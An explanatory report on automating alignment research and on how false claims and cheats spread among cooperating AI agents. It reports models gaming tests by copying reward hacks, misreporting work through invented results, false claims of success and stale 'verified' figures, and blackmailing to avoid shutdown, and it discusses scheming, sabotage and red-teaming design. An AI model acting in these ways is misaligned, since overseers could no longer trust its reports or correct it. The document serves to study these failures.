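# Automated alignment research: how the ease of checking work affects shared errors among AI agents

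## The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of this work. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an iterative, empirical process in which researchers try to align capable systems, see which techniques work, and refine them. Much of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research, such as writing code, training models and running experiments. Researchers also design tests for dishonesty and other bad behaviour, and attack their own models to find out what makes them misbehave, which is known as red teaming. A research agent is an AI model that plans and carries out such tasks with tools, alone or with other agents.

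Developers want agents to do alignment research because they expect to be short of people and time. Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that safely building AI far more capable than humans would plausibly take a huge amount of difficult work, and if AI advances quickly, that work will have to be done very fast. Human researchers are slow and few. Anthropic gave a similar reason in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Its Claude models have begun to help build their own successors, and it wants safety research to keep pace.

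### How the plan works

The clearest description of the plan comes from people who worry about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, wrote from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body. They model AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before: Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1. The end product is a safety assessment, an overall estimate, built from many results, of

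P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, and copies of it join the workforce that will assess Agent N+2. As N grows, people hand over more of the research to the agents.

The developer needs the assessment to show low risk and to be calibrated. If a developer made many assessments that each put the risk at 1%, about one in a hundred of the assessed models should turn out to be scheming. When the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment also has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of the agent after it.

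A safety assessment has no fixed format. Bowkis and colleagues would count a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, a compilation of experiments, or the judgement of one person or one AI. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and the independent evaluator METR examined one part of it, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Careful reviewers with good access can therefore accept an assessment's main conclusion and still doubt an important part of it.

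People must first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then supplies evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 about Agent 2, and so on, up to arbitrarily powerful systems. The hope is that if each step in capability is small, each agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next.

A mistake anywhere in the chain affects every later assessment. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance, an illustrative figure, of clearing a scheming model. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Every later assessment would then rely partly on that model's work.

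Early on, agents optimise against metrics that people have chosen, generate test environments and monitor other models' outputs, while people set the research directions and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents propose the metrics and directions and increasingly write the assessments, perhaps using concepts that their reviewers do not know. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body judging the results of a research grant.

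### Where the idea came from

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people could solve part of the alignment problem and build a system aligned and capable enough to help with the rest. OpenAI adopted this as its stated goal that August. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

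In an interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike explained the arithmetic of the plan, which was to hand over types of task one at a time, rather than replace employees one at a time, until agents did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If human time is the only bottleneck and agents do a share *a* of the work, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. At 99%, each hour of human attention therefore has to cover a hundred times as much research. Leike said that people could not look at all of it in detail and would miss important bugs, so the team wanted AI systems to help with the evaluation.

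Filan put a common objection to Leike. An automated researcher would have to be creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and if people can already make such a system safe, it is unclear what is left for it to solve. Leike answered that a roughly human-level system would start by working out how to align the next, somewhat better version of itself rather than a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues later wrote down this chain, in which each version helps align the next.

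### How much agents already do

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), described a good part of the plan as ordinary practice. Claude was writing almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. It could run standard workflows, such as testing a model or fine-tuning it on examples, mostly on its own. It also did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model said and did. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants and coding tools.

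Claude was also doing automated auditing, where one model plays out a scenario designed to elicit misbehavior from a second model and a third model grades the result. Leike called this very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment. So AI systems already supplied some of the main evidence on whether other AI systems were aligned.

Leike reported that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve models on hard tasks without clear criteria, and that they "haven't really made much progress". Leike argued that this did not have to block the plan, because researchers had made many areas of alignment measurable, decisions of taste took up only a small fraction of their time, and agents could make up for poor taste by trying many things and replicating the interesting results. Replication does seem to help with errors that come from chance, but it helps less with a mistake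 that every copy of the same model is inclined to make.

The automated share has grown quickly since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Agents had also run a safety project from hypotheses to results, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In August agents found training methods that reduced ten measurable alignment failures (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Anthropic still considered human judgement better for choosing problems worth the effort, telling which results to trust, and knowing when to give up on an approach.

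In September the company published a broader measure, covering all its AI research and development rather than alignment alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy. The company got these numbers by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, having Claude study how people and agents carried them out, and having a separate Claude model assign the level of AI involvement.

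According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further inspection, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures give a sense of how limited human review has become, but they don't measure how many research errors people miss, because the monitoring looks for dangerous actions, not mistaken findings.

AI is making AI development faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks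 with clear answers, and it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work. This gap matters for alignment because safety assessments require a lot of messier work.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Leike and place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. For example, writing code to measure how often a model gives false answers is a crisp task, because the code either runs and counts correctly or does not.

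A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. An example from alignment is deciding whether a model in a red-teaming transcript tried to mislead its user or was merely confused. A fuzzy task can still be easy. People recognise a picture of a bus without trouble, even though they cannot easily specify what makes it one, and their answers are good enough to train a model on.

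The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers may experiment on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to have some defect so that they can study it. Someone then has to judge how much the result reveals about whether the next generation of agents is scheming. If they give the experiment too much weight, every assessment that relies on it inherits the mistake. Asking more reviewers may not help if they share the same bias.

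Alignment research involves more work that is hard to check than capabilities research does. Researchers can train a model to be better at mathematics, score it on a benchmark and try again, but they cannot test whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic by giving it the chance. They have to rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the property they care about, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network. They must then judge what the proxies show about that property. Carlsmith treats conceptual alignment research as the part to automate last, with help from everything automated before it.

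The fuzzy parts are also spread throughout the research, which makes them hard for a reviewer to find. Even a red-teaming exercise, which looks crisp at first, requires an agent to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what the model did and what to put in the write-up. The main disagreement between Leike and Bowkis and colleagues is probably over whether judgement is a small and separate part of the research. If it is, people can keep it for themselves while agents do the rest, but if judgement is needed throughout, delegating the crisp work delegates a lot of it too.

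### Failing without knowing it

An agent can get these judgements wrong without any bad intent. One way is confabulation, in which a model produces a false statement and treats it as fact. For example, an agent's control experiment might crash, and the agent might report a result for it anyway, then reason from that result as though it were real. This can lead to error reinforcement, in which agents repeat a false claim, build on it and grow more confident in it, though none of them has checked it. A second agent might read the invented result in the project notes and design a study around it, and a third might count that study as confirmation.

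Scheming and sabotage differ from mistakes because both are deliberate. A scheming agent pursues a hidden objective, and a saboteur damages the research on purpose. Developers could correctly conclude that no agent on a project was scheming and still end up with a false finding. It can be hard to tell from the output alone whether an error was deliberate. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They call this lying, but a false report of success looks the same with or without intent.

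Sabotage is one of three ways they think the plan could fail. In another, agents and people look together for a way to align Agent N+1 and do not find one. That would be bad, but everyone would know, and the developer could hold the model back. They worry most about the third, in which the research looks compelling and the assessment shows low risk, but both contain errors that nobody has noticed. The developer then deploys a misaligned model, confident that it is aligned.

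Other sciences recover from shared errors because someone eventually finds the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, on little evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. That delay did little harm, but an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error, and by then the harm could be irreversible.

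Bowkis and colleagues expect the surviving errors to be mainly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training on human approval teaches agents to avoid only the mistakes people notice. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about training and could be wrong. Agents often write the tests for their own code, and an error might be more likely to go unnoticed if it passes a bad test that everyone trusts than if it concerns a fuzzy question that people know to argue about. Does the evidence show that the errors research agents come to share tend to be where human checking is weakest?

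## What makes a research result cheap or costly to check

Checking can be weak in several ways, and it helps to separate them before asking whether shared errors gather where checking is weakest. A test may take one second but cover almost nothing that matters, and a panel of experts may agree and still be wrong. Five properties matter for research agents: the cost and speed of the check, whether the checkers agree, how much the check covers of what people care about, how hard it is to game, and whether anyone can get its answer safely.

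### The properties of a check

The effort needed to check an answer varies widely, even among problems with a definite answer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives several examples. A finished Sudoku takes moments to check and much longer to solve. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to compute. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but a computer can run a good set of test cases on any number of programs. Someone still has to write the tests and know whether they are good.

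Checkers usually agree in mathematics but rarely do in debates over research strategy. Leike told Filan in 2023 that alignment experts disagreed a lot about the most promising directions. Carlsmith noted in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that such disagreement makes the target of automation unclear, since it is hard to say what research at the level of the best humans looks like if people cannot agree on which existing work is good. Even when reviewers agree, they can be wrong because they share a bias.

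Coverage is the part of the question that a check examines. The answer key for a mathematics competition covers the final number but not the reasoning, so a contestant whose two mistakes cancelled out would still get the point. Similarly, rerunning an experiment shows whether the numbers come out the same, but not whether the experiment measured the right thing.

Gaps in coverage do more damage when a system has learned to exploit them. Carlsmith lists sycophancy, in which an AI plays to its evaluator's biases, and reward hacking, in which it gets a good grade by cheating, for example by bypassing the tests. How reliable a check is therefore depends partly on who did the work. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't make up something that good. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence.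 Similarly, a code review may be good enough to find a colleague's accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. An honest research agent may fall between these cases, since it isn't trying to hide anything but its training may have favoured whatever reviewers let through.

Wei uses a similar list to make a prediction called verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei's conditions are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except ranking. Hardly anyone builds benchmarks from tasks that are hard to verify, so fast progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about those tasks. Wei's list does not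 include safety, presumably because checking a solution to a task like Sudoku puts nobody at risk.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether some clear quantitative measure improved. The standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Some alignment work is also of this type, such as lowering the rate at which a model hacks its rewards.

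Normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of answering these because scientists can run another experiment, and in mathematics and logic they have formal methods for telling whether an argument is correct. Fields with less of either tend to struggle. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists find it hard to settle disputes over theories that make no testable predictions.

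Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science. In a 2025 study, for example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and change a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. The speed advantage would shrink if the important experiments required training large models from scratch.

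Conceptual research addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle by the time someone needs the answer. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, examples include theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, overall strategies and safety cases. The label doesn't depend on how deep the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it. Work can also leave the category when it becomes testable. Early arguments that AI systems might deceive their trainers were hard to test until models became capable enough to experiment on.

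For conceptual research the main check is what Carlsmith calls "humans think about it". People think, argue and come to a view, but no later result shows them whether they were right. Carlsmith's evidence that this check is weak is mostly historical. Disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism are more widespread and last longer than those in the empirical sciences. Human judgement still provides some signal, since philosophers often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the conclusions. That might help with Carlsmith's immediate aim of getting agents to produce work as good as the best human work, but it helps less with a safety assessment, where the conclusion has to be right.

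Normal science is a very broad category, though, and some of the fields in it have corrected their mistakes much better than others.

### How science corrects its mistakes

Physics is an encouraging example. If the aether existed, the measured speed of light should have varied slightly with its direction relative to the Earth's motion. Michelson and Morley built an instrument sensitive enough to detect the difference and found almost none. Other physicists could safely repeat the measurement. Bowkis and colleagues credit scientific progress to iteration rather than good individual judgement. Scientists propose several hypotheses, build on them, find that some fail and revise them.

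Psychologists also run experiments, but iteration has worked less well for them because psychological hypotheses are hard to verify with high confidence. In a 2015 project that Bowkis and colleagues cite, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Almost all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only about 36% of the repeats did. Bowkis and colleagues add that a field's reliability can fall as well as rise. At any given moment, researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment findings are right or wrong.

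Alignment seems to have something in common with both physics and psychology. Researchers have better experimental access to their subject than most physicists do, but, like psychologists, they struggle to say what a measurement means. They can run an honesty test ten thousand times and still not know whether the model is honest or just good at recognising tests.

So far, iteration has worked reasonably well on failures that developers can see and that are small enough to learn from. Leike recalled in *Alignment is not solved* that several earlier models cheated on tests or deceived people, and that most would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some fairly simple additions to its training to address the blackmail, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the measured rate was essentially zero. But Leike described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still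 read and understand what the models produce.

### When the decisive test is unsafe

Those conditions may not last. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin argued that researchers often have to trade off direct feedback against safe feedback. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

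For capabilities research, this trade-off is fairly mild. A company that wants productive AI can give the system real work and see whether it makes money. A bad result may be expensive or lead to a lawsuit, but the company can learn from it and try again. Real-world feedback also helps with fuzzy tasks. A document about company culture is hard to score, but a good one may eventually affect profit. A good research idea eventually improves benchmark scores.

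The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned, so researchers rely on proxies. Some of these become less informative when agents optimise for them. For example, an agent can learn to write alignment research that looks good to human evaluators without learning to write good alignment research. Griffin concludes that automated alignment could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle, because capabilities research would keep getting feedback that alignment research could not safely get. Automating capabilities research may still produce a misaligned system, and Griffin claims only that the feedback itself is not what makes it dangerous.

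The argument is strongest for claims about what a much more capable system would do with real power. It is weak for claims such as "this training method makes this small model lie less", which researchers can test directly at no risk. There may also be useful tests between harmless lab experiments and full deployment. Drug companies begin with a few volunteers and low doses, and AI developers can begin with a few users and limited permissions. This would help a great deal if a model's behaviour with limited permissions predicted its behaviour without those limits, but whether it does is another fuzzy judgement about a proxy. Griffin leaves open whether alignment has reasonably safe and direct tasks, and treats the question as a crux for whether automated alignment can keep up.

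### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's optimism about the plan rests partly on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike gave several examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Finding a bug in a large codebase is hard, but confirming it is much easier if someone points to the line and gives an input that triggers the bug. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and people can choose a smartphone that they could never build. In computer science, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that some of these problems have no quick method for finding a solution.

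Leike thinks the same holds for academic research, including alignment research. If it did not, people with good alignment ideas would have trouble convincing anyone else, and the field would have to wait for everyone to come up with the same ideas independently. Leike finds that implausible. In the talk, Leike also acknowledged exceptions in cryptography and was unsure whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

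The NP example cannot show that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only problems with solutions that are quick to check. For other tasks, checking can be harder than producing a solution. For example, anyone can write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. Developers could do the same with alignment research and accept only work that people can follow. This works as long as there is enough such research to align the next model. If there isn't, the developer at least knows that it has no solution.

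A programmer can check the claim that line 40 contains a bug by running the program on an input that makes it fail. The claim that a program has no bugs is harder to check because it covers every line and every input. A safety assessment is closer to this second claim. AI assistants that point out flaws would still be useful, because people could confirm and fix each one. But once the assistants stop finding flaws, people need to know how good the assistants are at finding them before concluding that none are left.

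Optimisation makes research results harder to check. A commenter on a forum post linking to Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it. The commenter concluded that evaluation is then no easier than generation. A reply said it was very unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research. Leike raised the same worry in the 2023 talk and said that knowing which tasks people can trust AI systems with is a core difficulty.

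Leike's argument about communication shows that researchers can understand and adopt each other's ideas, but not that they can tell whether those ideas are right. The idea of the aether, for example, spread easily through physics even though it was wrong.

Even when checking a result is easier than producing it, checking can still take too much time. Suppose a result takes a person *g* hours to produce and *v* hours to check. If agents produce it using no human time and people check every result, output per human hour grows by a factor of *g*/*v*. For a result that takes 100 hours to produce and 20 to check, that factor is 5. The hundredfold gain that Leike described to Filan would require checking to take at most 1% as long as producing. Code with good tests might meet that standard, but careful review of a research paper almost certainly would not. Developers who want the full speed-up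 will have to check only a sample of the work or give much of the checking to agents.

### Seven research tasks compared

The table rates seven tasks on the five properties. The ratings are rough judgements, and individual pieces of work will differ. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

| Task | Cost and speed | Agreement among checkers | What the check covers | How hard it is to game | Is feedback safe? |
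|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Seconds with tests, hours to read | High | The behaviour that the tests exercise | Moderately hard; code can fit the tests and still be wrong | Yes |
| Formal proof | Usually fast, by computer | Very high | The exact statement proved, not its relevance | Very hard | Yes |
| Raising a benchmark score | Minutes to days | High about the score | Only what the benchmark measures | Often easy | Usually |
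| Model organism study | Days or weeks to repeat | High about the data, lower about their meaning | The model that researchers altered, not models in general | Moderately hard | Mostly, with weak models |
| Interpreting an interpretability result | Days or more, with follow-up experiments | Mixed | The predictions that someone has tested | Fairly easy; several stories may fit | Yes |
| Safety assessment | Weeks or longer | Often low on the overall estimate | Individual results better than their combined weight | Fairly easy | No, if the test is deployment |
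| Conceptual argument about future systems | Hours to read, perhaps years to settle | Low | Consistency more than truth | Easy; persuasive writing helps | Often not, and rarely in time |

A result is often easy to check in some ways and hard to check in others. A formal proof and a benchmark score are both quick to check, and experts will agree about both, but a score is much easier to raise without achieving what people wanted. Even a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. Another team can repeat a model organism study, which tests a deliberately altered model, and get the same numbers, but still disagree about what they mean for a model that nobody has altered in this way.

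Interpretability researchers can improve a check on an explanation by testing what it predicts. Carlsmith cites 2025 work in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model worked backwards to produce false reasoning for an answer. They also intervened on the parts of the network they thought responsible, to see whether the model's behaviour changed as their explanation predicted. An explanation that passes this test is more credible than one that only fits the original data, but researchers still have to judge whether a different explanation would have predicted the same change.

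### Judgement calls inside red teaming

Automated red teaming seems to belong near the top of the table because its result is a number. If an agent reports that the target model tried to deceive its user in 3 of 200 transcripts (1.5%), a reviewer can quickly check that the code ran and that the agent counted correctly.

But the agent first had to decide what counts as deception. If it looked only for false statements, it would miss a model that misled people by leaving things out. It also had to invent the scenarios. *Alignment is not solved* gives as examples a shopping assistant on the dark web and a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. A model might behave well in such a scenario because it is aligned, or because the scenario is so strange that the model suspects it is being tested.

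The agent may also reveal to the target model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which the target model can then read. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also work out who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could leak information in ways no reviewer would check for.

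Grading affects the result just as much. Suppose 12 of the 200 transcripts contain a false statement to the user, and the model that grades them attributes nine of these to confusion, leaving the three in the report. A stricter grader would have counted all 12 and given a rate of 6% from the same transcripts and the same correct code. The agent then decides whether to mention the other nine, or any scenarios it dropped, in the write-up.

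Researchers disagree about how many of the choices behind a figure like "1.5%" matter. Rerunning the code doesn't test any of them, and an agent that later finds the figure in the project notes may not know that anyone made these choices.

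## How a false claim spreads among cooperating agents

An agent that finds a figure like "1.5%" in the project notes often has no obvious reason to doubt it. If the figure is wrong, the agent can pass the error on without making any new mistake.

Error reinforcement can happen in several steps. First, an agent fills a gap with a made-up claim. The claim then enters a shared record, meaning files, messages or notes that several agents read and write. When agents summarise the record, they leave out the claim's source and any doubts about it. Other agents agree with the claim or build on it, and a later reader mistakes the repetition for confirmation.

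### A contact list that never existed

The organisation AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. In 2025, four of them decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 was mainly responsible for finding a venue, and made up a budget for it. Later it made up a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

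All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues. Eventually the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

AI Digest thought that o3 made things up more than the other agents, and that the others tended to take its claims at face value and write them into their memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, made some good artwork for the event, sent one picture to the others, who ignored it, and then seemed to forget about the rest. AI Digest does not know why the agents remembered the list but not the artwork. Perhaps agents are more likely to remember a missing file because it gives each of them something to do.

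Agents in the Village often invented things in this way. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had invented most of the addresses. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may invent less.

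### Figures that agents marked as verified

Failure-First, an AI safety research project, found a similar problem in its own records, which several agents maintained. One file listed 17,311 test results as graded by an AI model and 220 as still ungraded. A person who queried the database found that the real numbers were 10,944 and 6,342, so the file had overstated the number of graded results by 58%.

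The file had a "Last verified" date at the top, which agents kept updating while copying the old number. At least once, an agent "verified" the number against a second file, but agents had filled in that file from the first, so the two agreed. Checking the totals would not have revealed the problem either, since the false figures add up to 17,531 and the true ones to 17,286, a difference of only 1.4%.

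Failure-First blames its own instructions, which rewarded efficiency. An agent that queried the database again when the answer was already in the file would have seemed to be wasting effort. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one case in one project, and the project has not established which session introduced the wrong figure.

Anyone could have checked the contact list or the graded results in seconds by opening a file or querying a database. An easy check does not protect a group of agents if they think someone has already done it. People discovered both errors through an easy check, so these cases are little evidence of how common such errors are where checking is hard. A false claim about what an experiment means could spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

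### Claims get harder to check as they travel

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured what happens to an error as it passes along a chain of agents. They planted 346 false claims in a financial analysis that four agents carried out in sequence. In their model, a claim begins as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. For example, a wrong revenue figure might lead to a wrong growth rate, and then to a sentence about the company's strong momentum, which gives the reader no number to look up.

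OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. The estimated chance of an error escaping was 24.6% at the first handoff between stages, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Checking at every handoff left 16.2% of the errors in place. Using the same tools only at the end left 58.4%, an improvement of just 2.3 percentage points over no checking.

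Errors are easier to catch in financial analysis because the original documents are available for comparison. In alignment research, the last stage might be a safety assessment that reports "little evidence of deception", written several summaries after somebody decided what to count as deception. An error can therefore start in a crisp task and end up in a fuzzy one, where it may be harder to find.

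### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up bad methods from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to change the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by having its code return the wrong answer for that input.

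In the team experiments, agents could also read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled each piece of code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because one test was wrong, the check accepted code that cheated and rejected correct code.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The table gives its main results, which come from several experiments with slightly different conditions.

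| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

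In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling teams that their code would count as accepted if it passed every test they could see. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

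Showing agents a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. To test whether the label mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its status. The odds of copying were about 22 times higher when the cheat was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected, its acceptance was marked as reversed, or it had no label. Even so, most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had rejected.

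Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Cheating may spread because agents take an accepted cheat as permission. Another possible explanation is that any cheat, accepted or not, shows agents how to pass a test that no correct code can pass, which would explain why rejection helped only partly. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

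Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty). The difference mostly disappeared if a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

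Warnings helped, depending on when and where they appeared. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. One warning in the chat reduced this to 12 agents, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A note from an honest agent in the record had almost no effect. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, most agents ignored even the chat warning. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

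Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These experiments measure copied rule-breaking on coding tasks with a faulty test, not sincere false belief. The agents knew the rule, and some reasoned explicitly that past records suggested the team tolerated breaking it. Every task was a programming problem, so the results cannot show whether bad work spreads more easily in some kinds of research than in others. They do suggest that a flawed check can be worse than no check, because agents treat its approval of earlier work as a reason to copy that work. An honest agent would probably also give extra weight to a false finding labeled "accepted",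 but that would need a separate test.

### When other agents insist on a false answer

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring belief. It studied an AI version of the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. The effect is named after the common false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

They put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models. An agent first answered each question alone. It then read a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer, and answered again. The main measure, the reality shift rate, is

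σ = (questions right alone but wrong after the discussion) / (questions right alone).

After a discussion among agents with no special roles, σ was 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 27% for GPT-5 and 69% for Qwen3-32B. In another version, five agents played different parts. One proposed the false answer, one made up supporting details, one stressed that everyone agreed, one posed as an expert, and one had doubts at first but then agreed. This raised σ for Claude 4 Sonnet to 35%.

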